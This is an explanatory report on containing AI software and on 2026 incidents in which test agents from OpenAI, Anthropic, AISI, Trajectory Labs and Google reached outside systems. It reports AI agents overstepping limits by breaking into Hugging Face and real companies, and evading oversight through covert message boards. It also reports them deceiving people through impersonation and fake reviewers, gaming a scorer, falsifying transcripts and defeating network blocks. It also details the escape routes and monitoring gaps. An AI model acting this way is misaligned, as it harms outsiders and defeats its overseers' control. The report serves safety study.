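# Containing AI software with dangerous capabilities and preventing its accidental release

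## What containment and accidental release mean for AI software

Containment means the measures that keep AI software, and the effects of its actions, inside the systems that people have chosen for it. An accidental release happens when the software or its effects reach other systems without anyone in charge intending it. Biologists who handle dangerous microbes have long used both terms. They matter for computing because AI developers now build and test systems that can break into computers. In July 2026, agents that the developer OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Within weeks, the rival developer Anthropic and the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests new models, disclosed incidents of their own.

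### Models, weights, agents and sandboxes

A trained AI model is, in practice, a very large file of numbers called weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a proposal for graded release of AI models, describes them as the parameters that set how a model prioritises different aspects of its input. Training adjusts these numbers, and the file holds what the model has learned. Anyone who has the file can copy it like any other, and can run the model if they have enough computing power.

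A model alone only turns input into output. Agents are models connected to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, which they use to act over many steps "all on their own", as Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* puts it. The model produces a command, a surrounding program executes it, and the result returns to the model as input for the next command. This loop can repeat thousands of times for a hard task. The weights are commonly on different machines from those that run the commands, so an agent can act in distant places without its weights moving.

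The commands usually run in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment for untrusted software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's sandboxes as virtual computers in the cloud that limit what code a model can run and whether its actions can affect the outside world. Many sandboxes allow some outside access, because an agent that writes software needs to install other people's software packages and some tasks need a browser. According to OpenAI's technical report on the July incident, the restrictions varied between workloads, and sandboxes got packages through an internal server so that they would not contact public sources directly. That server could reach the internet, so outbound access has to mean any path by which software in a sandbox can reach outside systems, directly or through another service.

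A task also has a scope, meaning the targets, actions and network areas it permits. A sandbox imposes technical limits, whereas scope often exists only as an instruction to the agent or a line in the tester's plan. If the sandbox has internet access, an agent can go far beyond the task's scope without escaping the sandbox.

### Why developers switch the safeguards off

Developers train publicly sold models to refuse harmful requests, use separate filters called classifiers to block dangerous uses, and monitor what customers do. They often switch off some of these protections during a capability evaluation, which tests what a model can do. If a model refuses to attempt a break-in, testers don't learn whether it could have succeeded, which they want to know before release, when they decide which safeguards the product needs.

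Many cyber evaluations are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the agent has to break into another machine and fetch secret text that the testers have hidden there. Testers differ in how much protection they remove. The models in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) ran without classifiers or the usual monitoring but kept their safety training. Anthropic sometimes also tests "helpful-only" versions that lack this training. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the agents in its July test were also given internet access because a capable human attacker would have it.

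Joshua Saxe, a security specialist who formerly worked at Meta, said in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* that such testing was "totally normal" and that what had changed was the power of the models. But without safeguards, a test's safety depends almost entirely on containment. Anthropic acknowledges that such a test "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained."

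Another hazard in tests is reward hacking, which means earning a task's reward in a way its designers did not intend. OpenAI describes an old game-playing program that circled a boat-race course, repeatedly collecting the same targets, and never finished the race. In a cyber test with outbound access, the unintended method can involve a computer that belongs to someone outside the test.

*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) lists at least eleven cases from evaluations, including some with models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. That count probably makes the danger seem more specific to testing than it is, because evaluators keep transcripts and several of them went back and read theirs after July.

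### Four things that can get out

Model weights are the hardest part of AI software to recover after a release. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a developer can do while it hosts a model itself, which includes monitoring use, limiting its rate, investigating abuse, revoking access, updating the safeguards and discontinuing the model. Once someone else has the weights, the developer can do none of these things to that copy, and the holder can remove the safety mechanisms and share the result. Recovering the weights would mean finding and deleting every copy, and no search can prove that none remains. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls open publication irreversible for this reason. A leak to one known recipient offers a better chance of recovery, since that recipient might cooperate or a court might compel deletion, but other copies may still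 exist. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accordingly asks for tools to trace harmful models already in circulation. Even inside one company, the search takes time. OpenAI had locked down the weights of the model family behind the July intrusion by 23 July, but found and shut down one more saved version on 29 July.

The situation is different when a running agent reaches outside systems, because the model stays on its original machines and sends out only commands. Operators can often contain it again quickly by stopping the run and cutting its connections. AISI ended all runs of its evaluation and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert on 28 July. But the unsanctioned activity had started on 25 July, and stopping an agent does not undo what it has already done, such as copying data or sending messages that people have since read.

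Self-propagating software is a program that makes working copies of itself on other machines. An agent could write an ordinary computer worm, which is small and runs almost anywhere but does not carry the model. Or an AI system could copy its own weights to new machines and start itself there, which needs far more computing power on each machine. In both cases, the spread depends on the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of new copies that one copy produces before someone removes it. One initial copy leads on average to Rⁿ copies in the nth generation. If R is 2, the tenth generation has about a thousand copies on average. If R is one half, the whole outbreak averages two copies, including the first. Regaining control of such software requires pushing R below one, by fixing the weakness it exploits and removing copies faster than they arise, and keeping it there until the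 last copy is gone.

IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* quotes a September 2026 warning from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers under common control. This is a forecast, not a description of what has already happened, and one of Anthropic's own incidents differed from it. An agent published a booby-trapped software package in a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour, and the package ran on 15 real systems. Those systems had fetched it themselves, and Anthropic describes no copying from one of them to the next.

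That package is a remnant, as are planted files, accounts, exposed credentials and anything else an agent leaves behind after its run. Cleaning up remnants means listing and deleting them, replacing every password or key the agent could have seen, and rebuilding any machines that nobody can confirm are safe. Much of this depends on other people. The registry's own security systems removed Anthropic's package, and AISI needed help from GitHub, where its agents had left material. Later agents can also use remnants. At AISI, later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left, and at OpenAI, a different model used material left from previous runs to regain administrator access.

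### Accident, theft, publication and misuse

People can also release AI software intentionally. An outsider or a disloyal employee may steal the weights, or the owner may deliberately publish them for anyone to download. Owners often have good reasons to publish. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* lists private local use, adaptation to neglected languages, independent auditing and less dependence on a few companies among the benefits. Misuse is the harmful use of a model by someone who has access to it. It can happen without the model leaving containment, since a criminal can use the model through an ordinary customer account.

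The categories call for different defences. Security against intruders addresses theft, release policy governs publication, and customer checks address misuse. Containment addresses accidents, which involve no human adversary and no decision to release. AISI made this distinction after its own incident, when it wrote that harm may come from capable agents in privileged research settings as well as from people who misuse public models.

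Accidental release and theft can have the same consequences. Weights leaked by mistake are as hard to recall as stolen ones, and an attacker may soon use a password that an agent exposed by accident. The publication of open-weight models also limits what containment can achieve over the years. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the lead of the best closed models over the best open-weight ones at less than a year on prominent benchmarks. If that holds, containing one dangerous model gives defenders more time but does not permanently prevent others from gaining its capabilities.

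Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’: Stuart Russell’s warning about AI agents rings true* reports that a United Nations scientific panel uses "loss of control" for a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. This overlaps with accidental release, but either can happen without the other, since people may stop a released agent within the hour or may be unable to direct one that never leaves its sandbox.

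### A borderline case: the agent with permission to go online

AISI's incident is a hard case for the definition because no containment barrier failed. The institute ran a cyber challenge 122 times with seven models and deliberately gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools. In 10 runs, agents took 19 actions beyond the scope of the test, 17 of them by agents running Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented people to press for the code's approval, but a human maintainer refused. AISI insists that no model escaped its sandbox, and its evidence supports that.

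It was still an accidental release by the definition used here. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could get tools, but their actions affected outsiders, which nobody at AISI had intended. AISI never told the agents to leave outsiders alone and had earlier judged the risk of open access acceptable, which is some reason not to call the release accidental, but accepting a risk is different from intending the result.

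Investigators should judge whether a release was accidental by the test plan, which they can read, mainly because they cannot settle what the software intended. AISI could not say when its agent registered that its actions were real, and called the evidence mixed. Experts who looked at the OpenAI intrusion disagreed over the word "rogue". Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, told Scientific American that the agent had done what it was asked and had cheated. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, accepted the word in the sense that the behaviour went far beyond what OpenAI intended. An agent's apparent aims still matter for repairing the model.

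Two tests in October 2026 come close to a controlled comparison. The company Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible task, to retrieve answers to non-existent problems in a mathematics benchmark run by the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* records that the agents probed its site and impersonated its staff but reached no private data. The first contact, on 20 October, came without Epoch's consent, according to TecnoAndroid's *Gemini*. From 26 October Epoch took part knowing that the agents would have internet access, and they behaved in much the same way, with even more requests to the site. The two episodes differ mainly in what the people on both sides had agreed to, and only the first is plainly an accident.

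In practice, a definition of this kind requires the operator to write down the scope before the run, including what outbound access is for, because an intention reconstructed afterwards can be made to fit whatever the software did.

### The order of the work

A team that plans to run dangerous AI software begins by reviewing past releases and near misses. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm outside containment but did not. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI disclosed one on 18 November 2026, in which an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them. The team can use a record of such events to judge the hazard, which is what its own software could do if it got out and how far it could spread.

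Next, the team has to ask how much of the software's behaviour anyone can predict. Prediction is limited by emergent behaviour, which is behaviour of a whole system that nobody designed or predicted from its parts or from smaller versions. For example, OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be separate, built themselves a shared message board. The hazard and the remaining uncertainty together determine how strict the containment should be. Biologists make this decision using biosafety levels, four graded sets of laboratory practices and equipment for work with biological agents.

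The team isolates the software only after this, in layers that do not share a weakness. A common-cause failure is one fault that defeats several layers at once, as when a single administrator password opens the sandbox, the network filter and the logs. The team checks the setup before the run starts to catch misconfiguration, which is a setting that makes a system behave differently from how its operators believe it does. Anthropic told the models in their prompts that they had no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet.

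People monitor the run and need the authority and the means to stop it. Afterwards they clean up and report what happened, first to the owners of affected systems. Those owners may have no other way of finding out. Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations, and the two that the company managed to reach had not noticed.

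## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

The intrusion into Hugging Face is the best documented accidental release of AI software so far. OpenAI published a technical report on it on 26 August 2026. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published an independent account the same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI's report covers events from April to the end of July, including its own staff's decisions. METR's investigation concentrated on the agents' records from the week of the attack, and its agreement with OpenAI excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and response. Most of what outsiders know about the missed warnings therefore comes from OpenAI.

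### The test and its sandbox

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent is given software with a known weakness and must build a working attack that exploits it. The agent proves it succeeded by retrieving a hidden piece of text called a flag, as in other capture-the-flag exercises. OpenAI ran the test without its classifiers and intended to use the results to design safeguards.

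Two models took part in the intrusion, the commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype of similar size. OpenAI had trained the prototype to be persistent and to work with other agents, and did not plan to release it. METR estimates that about 95% of the agents involved ran on the prototype.

Each agent worked in its own container, an isolated environment for running software, with no direct connection to the internet. OpenAI says it designed the controls to guard against unauthorised outbound traffic, visits to prohibited destinations and untraceable network activity. But some tasks needed software packages, so OpenAI let the agents reach the internal service that supplied them and made installation more reliable.

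The service's second weakness, besides its route to the internet, was that many agents used it at once, often with the same login credential. METR notes that the software wasn't designed to keep its users' activity apart, so an agent could find what another had left there. The agents' separation from the internet and from each other both depended on this service, which created the risk of a common-cause failure, where a single fault could defeat both barriers.

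### Warnings from April to July

According to OpenAI's later reconstruction, an agent first left a file in the package service on 20 April. On 8 May, during a training run, an agent received a spreadsheet task that required files on Google Drive, which it could not reach. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent tried to get out through the package service and failed, but left a file there. On 12 May, another agent, which was missing a protein database, left a note asking any other agent to upload it. By 13 May, agents had begun finding such notes and adding their own. The credentials they had for installing packages let them do this without exploiting a security flaw.

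On 26 May, agents reached the internet through the service, partly by using information they had exchanged there. The same day, agents in another run used exposed login tokens belonging to Hugging Face users to create a repository on the company's site. This episode was an accidental release more than six weeks before the July intrusion, though OpenAI has no evidence that the two are connected.

Around that time, an internal team noticed the message board and cases of disallowed internet access. OpenAI does not describe any subsequent countermeasure, and agents continued to use the service in both ways throughout June.

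On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over the service. The next day, a security monitor raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the activity to the evaluation and found that agents were using the service as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI gives no reason for this advice, but attempted break-ins may have looked normal during a test of breaking in. The responders had identified the method of communication and the route that agents would use against Hugging Face two weeks later.

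The agents kept their access for another week, until their traffic overwhelmed the service and it failed late on 4 July. On 5 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. The responders took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. By the end of 6 July, they had brought up a clean replacement, removed the shared credential from new runs, blocked the flawed functions, restricted the requests that agents could make and reported the flaw to the service's developer. OpenAI told METR that the rebuild erased all the messages.

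These repairs were substantial, but the agents could still reach the service, and it was still connected to the internet. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet know that the message board existed or understand what the communication between agents meant. On-call staff had identified the board on 27 June, and another team had seen it in May. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

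The rebuild also could not change what the prototype had learned. OpenAI had trained it while the message board and the route to the internet were open. On 8 July, the day after the restart, its agents found a new way to leave messages.

### From the restart to the intrusion

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets large enough to run for days. METR's earliest records of the restarted runs begin at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July. Roughly three hours later, agents reached a public website through flaws in the shared service. Late on 8 July, one agent concluded that its task was impossible as set and posted a request for ideas. Within three hours of this first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on what became the main board.

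By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. They divided up work, passed notes to successors and developed conventions for vetoing one another's plans. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments. Some agents ran experiments to get results that would help others, even though the experiments were likely to ruin their own chances.

Most of this effort went into deceiving the test's automated scorer. Greenblatt (2026), Redwood's member of the team, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that within four hours the agents could work out the flag for any ExploitGym task without solving it. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI ran no such check, and METR understands that the agents could have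 got a perfect score by submitting the flags they already had. Instead, hundreds of them spent days investigating how the supposed check worked, and they went to Hugging Face looking for records of earlier test runs that might show this.

On 10 July, an agent found 14 working credentials for Hugging Face user accounts exposed in a public dataset and shared them on the board. The next day, the same agent found a way to make Hugging Face's servers disclose internal files, and other agents quickly joined in. By OpenAI's count, agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face workers, the server processes that handle users' datasets. In less than 13 hours, they went from controlling one worker to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They downloaded four private code repositories and some private data. METR estimates that about 700 agents joined the attack. Of the 533 that had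 been on the board for at least four hours beforehand, more than 90% took part.

Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all the main coordinators of the attack. METR doesn't know why, but suspects that an external process ended their runs. OpenAI did not yet know about the attack, so this cannot have been a deliberate response by the company. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

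### Detection and shutdown

Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer, to find out whether OpenAI's data was affected.

An alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July about unusual activity in the package service led OpenAI to its own agents. By then, agents were attacking OpenAI's research infrastructure, separately from the Hugging Face intrusion. Responders began to stop the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. According to OpenAI, in the five and a half hours after the alert, agents took full control of a machine that hosted the package service and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert.

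On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company. When they contacted Hugging Face, it had already replaced two of these credentials during its own clean-up, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI established the link nine days after the intrusion began and a week after Hugging Face had ended it.

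OpenAI blocked the evaluation from running, cut the research containers off from the package service and later removed the service from that environment. It announced the incident on 21 July. By 23 July, it had shut down all work with the prototype's model family, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the prototype and the models derived from it. It shut down the overlooked saved version on 29 July.

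OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring chains of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it acts, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The company made this judgement in hindsight, when it knew what to look for. An earlier alert would also have helped only if someone had acted on it, and the staff who received an alert on 27 June let the run continue.

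### Impossible tasks and persistence

The strongest evidence about what triggered the agents' behavior is which tasks they discussed on the message board. For 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), no model tested by OpenAI has produced a correct answer, despite many attempts. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

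According to METR, the benchmark's developers estimate that between 30% and 40% of the target programs cannot be attacked through the intended weakness. That would be at least 269 tasks, but there are only 198 that no model has solved. If the estimate is right, models have given "correct" answers to at least 70 or so tasks that have no legitimate solution, presumably by other routes. The number would be higher if some of the 198 are solvable, as they may be. These tasks cannot be identified from the flags alone, because OpenAI's scoring did not check how an agent had obtained a flag.

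An agent with an impossible task may keep trying alternatives until its budget runs out, whereas one with a solvable task can finish and stop. Because the tasks involve existing software, an obvious alternative is to look for other versions of it, and the package service was the place to look. There the agent would find messages from other agents in the same position.

OpenAI also found that participation in the message board rose with reasoning effort, which is how much reasoning text a model may produce. Some of the agents were allowed far more reasoning text than any customer gets. A longer run gives an agent more time to come across the board, so this result does not show that longer reasoning makes a model more willing to break rules. It is still a reason for caution when planning a test, because this behaviour is most likely to appear when an agent has a hard task and a large reasoning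 budget.

Training had rewarded similar behaviour before. In one training task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the interface had no way to set it. The agent gained administrator control of the machine, changed the time and received a reward. OpenAI later reviewed one of the prototype's training runs and found that such probing of the surrounding systems had become more common as training went on. Unauthorised communication between agents stayed about level overall, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data, rose sharply. OpenAI says it tries to repair faulty training tasks, but that the scale of its training makes it hard to ensure that every task can be solved as intended.

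### The dispute over the cause

OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, persistence over long runs and messages from other agents. The evidence supports a role for all three. "Rare" is fair in one respect, since only a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents used the board.

The conditions were not rare, though. More than a fifth of the tasks had never been solved, OpenAI had deliberately trained the prototype to persist and collaborate, and agents had been leaving one another notes since May. The note of 12 May also came from an agent that kept looking for help with an impossible task, in work unrelated to hacking. What happened was "unexpected" to the leaders of incident response in early July, but other staff had already seen the message board and the forbidden internet access. OpenAI concedes that, in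 hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

Other commentators put more weight on what the models did. In July, Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complained that few people seemed ready to acknowledge the implications. It said the models' motive was to steal the test's answers, but METR's later findings partly correct that account. METR had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the peak hour. The classifier marked 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as wanting solutions or records of earlier attempts, with most agents in both groups.

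Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that outsiders wanted to know how the model had rationalised its behaviour. The transcripts partly answer this question. The instructions told agents to use only the intended weakness, and many agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, so a simple misunderstanding of the scope cannot explain the attack. One agent justified continuing with "task impossible, peers doing it." METR describes one agent that refused to take part. It found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which an agent did so.

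These findings have limits. OpenAI chose the dates under review and removed some details before publication. The investigators had six days on its premises and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them very long, so they left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR says it cannot rule out that the model misled them. Agents had also falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, apparently as small trials. The count of 1,200 agents on the board comes from direct searches of a nearly complete record. The count of 700 attackers and the breakdown of motives are less certain because they depend on the model's classifications.

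The agents' conduct was clearly a cause, since agents that kept to their task would have done little harm with the same flawed service. That conduct depended heavily on how OpenAI ran the agents. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that using the instructions and surrounding software from its commercial products could reduce the tendency to attack systems outside the task more than a hundredfold. This is reassuring for customers but less so for a test with thousands of agents, because one agent can be enough to start an attack. In this incident, a single agent found both the credentials and the first way into Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of others followed.

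The remaining explanation is bad engineering, because a sandbox for software that breaks into computers should not contain a shared service with its own route to the internet. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* also reported alleged weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins, quoted in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, called the company's disclosure "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". He was criticizing the announcement, not the sandbox, but a company has an interest in an account that stresses the power of its models rather than its own mistakes.

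OpenAI's report supports much of the engineering criticism. OpenAI acknowledges that blocking direct internet access "proved insufficient" when agents could reach shared services, and it has since begun to rebuild its isolation in independent layers. Giving many runs the same credential was also poor practice by ordinary security standards. In OpenAI's defence, the network controls blocked direct access on 9 July, when an agent that had broken out of its container tried to go online. The agent got out only through flaws in the shared service that even the service's developer did not know about. Hugging Face's own production systems also failed to keep the agents out.

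That defence is much weaker for the decision to restart on 7 July than for the original design, because after 5 July OpenAI knew that agents had taken over the service. It repaired the known flaws and kept the service in use. Removing the service, as OpenAI did after 20 July, would have delayed every test that needed packages, but it would have closed the agents' main way out.

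## Other ways AI agents have got out

The agents that attacked Hugging Face had to exploit flaws in a shared service to get online. In most of the other known cases, the agents already had an internet connection. The connection was a mistake at Anthropic and deliberate at AISI, and the same outside testing company was responsible for it at several developers. Some agents got out during training or ordinary work rather than during a hacking test. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) collects such cases on his blog and had written 20 posts about them by 10 October, several on the same incidents.

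### A connection left open by mistake

Anthropic's July account covered three incidents across six evaluation runs. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR to examine, the company found a fourth incident, from January 2026, that it had missed in its first search. A later assessment by Anthropic covers all four. One outside partner had built all the capture-the-flag exercises. In each case, Anthropic believed the machines were offline and told its Claude models so, but a misconfiguration had left them online. None of the prompts said which systems were in scope. In each of the seven runs, a single agent worked alone for roughly 10 to 34 hours.

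Nobody noticed the incidents when they happened. Anthropic dates the earliest of the first three to April. It found them on 24 July, the day after it began rereading old transcripts in response to OpenAI's disclosure. The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic concedes that either company could have found the problem sooner through live monitoring or by looking more closely at the network logs.

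The worst damage came from four runs with Claude Opus 4.7. The exercise's fictional target company had a name that was also a real company's domain name. The agents took credentials from the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic reported in a later assessment that the model also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records, details missing from the July account.

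In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published the malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems. The agent took 1,881 actions in total. It reached the internet at action 30 and had settled on its plan by about action 70, but it didn't publish the package until around action 1,400. It spent most of the time in between trying to open the accounts it needed. Dozens of attempts failed, including a search for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. Anthropic now believes that all 15 systems belonged to security vendors that install new packages to inspect them, so the package probably never reached an ordinary user. But one vendor's scanner leaked its credentials, which the agent used to enter that vendor's live database. The agent was preparing another malicious package when the session timed out.

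When an internal research model could not reach its fictional target, it scanned about 9,000 real ones and broke into one company's application. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task. Tests therefore need to give agents a way to stop.

### How the four models responded to real targets

Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in its reasoning that the company was real, but attacked it anyway. It assumed the company was part of the exercise because the name matched and the model could reach it. Anthropic later replayed parts of the transcript with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, and the model went ahead much less often.

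The internal research model spent a long time testing whether its internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was working on a full replica. Later it noticed that the system it had broken into was in a cloud account unrelated to the exercise, and it stopped. In July, Anthropic saw this as a hopeful sign, because this model was the most recent of the three and the only one that had stopped by itself. But in most replays the model continued the attack, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

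Early on, Mythos 5 reasoned that uploading the package to the real registry would be an unacceptable attack on the real world. It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026. When security scanners began installing its package, it described them as scripted actors in the exercise.

Anthropic has studied the early version of Opus 4.6 much less, but its preliminary view is that the incident involving this model was no more severe than the other three. Comparisons between the models are weak because each faced a different exercise and three of the four incidents consist of a single run.

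### Why Anthropic revised its first account

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. It had told the models in its prompts that there was no internet, and they repeatedly called the internet a simulation in their reasoning text. On this account, the models sincerely believed that the real companies they attacked were fictional. Anthropic has since withdrawn that claim because it had inferred what the models believed from what they wrote.

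Several experiments with Mythos 5 changed its view. Researchers showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident by itself, and the copies labelled 79% of the pieces as probably coming from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly identified such evidence as real after only three of its actions, or about 1%. The researchers also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. It acknowledged that they might in about 88% of its answers shortly after it had committed to its plan, but in almost none by the time it published the package.

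In the most informative test, the researchers started the replays just before the model committed to publishing. When they added signs that the internet was real, the share of replays in which the model said the internet might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went on to act outside its sandbox stayed at about 45%. What the model wrote about its situation evidently had little influence on what it did next.

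When the researchers added a line saying explicitly that a host was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it. A model wholly indifferent to real damage would presumably have carried on, so the results fit better with one that interprets unclear evidence in whatever way lets it continue. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, and names recklessness as the other fault.

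Anthropic used AI models to grade most of these results and could not check every grade by hand. The replays also started from transcripts in which the model was already pursuing its plan, which may have made it more likely to continue. These problems affect comparisons between conditions less than they affect the absolute percentages, and the revised account relies mainly on comparisons.

Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the machines had been isolated as intended. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes that the company had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. The revision therefore adds a cause and keeps the original one. In practice, an operator cannot count on an agent to stop when it meets something real.

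Written limits help, but the experiments suggest their effect can fade. A reminder of the scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the next action, and in 40% when it came three turns earlier. These reminders came after the attack had begun. Anthropic thinks a clear scope in the original prompt would probably have prevented the agent from starting one.

### Access granted and scope exceeded

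AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access. It had seen no clear need to tell models with safety training to leave outsiders alone, but in 10 of the 122 runs agents did not leave them alone. AISI had not applied fine-grained network controls here, a safeguard it already used in all its other evaluations.

Mythos 5 took part in 43 of the runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 35. GPT-5.6 Sol's two unsanctioned actions came from a single run, so Mythos 5 must account for the other nine runs with unsanctioned actions, or about one in five of its runs. The five remaining models had 44 runs between them and took no unsanctioned actions. This is a large difference, but the runs were not independent. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by one agent, and later agents reused what it had left behind.

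In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to treat going beyond the scope as the only way to solve the task. Impossible tasks also preceded much of the trouble at OpenAI. But AISI found similar behaviour in runs where the agent had all the instructions it needed, so faulty tasks explain only part of the incident.

The worst sequence began when the agent apparently mistook a public software project for part of the exercise, according to passages from AISI's technical report that Willison reproduces. It emailed both of the project's maintainers under invented names. When someone warned publicly that its code was malicious, it denied this and used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer. A suspicious outsider ran the code in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly gained access to that environment. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but acknowledges that in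 several cases this depended on human vigilance rather than any technical barrier.

The activity went on unnoticed for three days, until AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Nobody had set up monitoring for the evaluation itself, so an agent using only ordinary connections might have continued for longer.

In October, Trajectory Labs gave its agents an impossible task to see whether they would break rules, and it repeatedly told them never to give up. According to TecnoAndroid, these agents, unlike those at Anthropic and AISI, ran with the safeguards in the model's commercial interface switched on. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI has not independently confirmed this.

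On 20 October, about 40 agents began searching Epoch AI's live website for administrator passwords and private test records. Epoch's staff noticed and set up a decoy and a channel the agents could use to message them. Within three hours, the agents had sent 36,411 requests to the decoy and 487 messages, some under the names of real Epoch employees. Trajectory Labs learned what had happened from the transcripts and told Epoch the next morning.

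The two organisations agreed to continue with a local copy of the site. But on 23 October, some agents recognised the copy, got around the measures meant to keep them on it, and returned to the live site. This was a failure of containment as well as a breach of scope, because Trajectory Labs had already tried to block their access to the live site. Agents also exchanged attack methods through a shared store of software packages, much as OpenAI's agents had done months earlier. In later tests on machines with no network, agents tried to disable a mock version of the control that blocked the connection, and succeeded in all three completed runs.

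Epoch AI counts three events in October and reports that the agents reached no private data in any of them. Geekweek's *Niewinny asystent?*, a Polish news report, adds that Trajectory Labs suspended all its tests on 2 November. The agents were ordered never to give up, so the experiment is a poor guide to how often agents do such things in ordinary use. But it is evidence that a model's commercial safeguards may fail to contain agents when someone is pressing them to continue.

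### One tester shared by several developers

The partner in Anthropic's incidents was Irregular, an Israeli company that builds simulated networks where developers can test their models' hacking skills. Meta, Google and OpenAI also used Irregular. All four developers relied on it to keep its exercises off the internet, and the same misconfiguration exposed tests by all four, making this a common-cause failure across companies.

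Meta confirmed on 5 August that its model Muse Spark had exploited a security weakness at another company during a test at Irregular. Republic World's *Google Gemini Hacked 3 Companies in Cybersecurity Test* reports that Meta said the case involved neither a sandbox escape nor a sophisticated attack. Also on 5 August, Willison noted OpenAI's disclosure that one of its models had attacked a real website with the same name as a fictional target.

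Google's cases took place in May. TechCentral.ie's *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies* reports that three fictional companies in the exercise shared names with real ones, and that the model broke into all three real companies. It guessed passwords in one case and found working ones in a public database in the other two. Google learned of the break-ins from Irregular in late July, according to TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing*. The public learned of them only on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal approached Google.

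A fault in the test environment had given Gemini internet access, so headlines about it "breaking out" are misleading. Khaleej Times' *Google's Gemini AI carried out cyberattacks, guessed passwords* (2026) quotes Heather Adkins, a Google vice president, as saying that the model thought the websites were part of the test and that it stopped in all three instances. If so, Gemini behaved better than Opus 4.7 did in a similar situation. But Anthropic's experience with its own first account is a reason to treat such statements cautiously until someone outside Google has examined the transcripts. Gemini had also entered protected systems before it stopped.

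Fictional target names that matched real companies contributed to cases at three of the four developers. This mistake was separate from the open connection, but each made the other more dangerous. A matching name does no harm on a sealed network, and an agent connected by accident has less reason to attack a third party if its target's name exists nowhere else.

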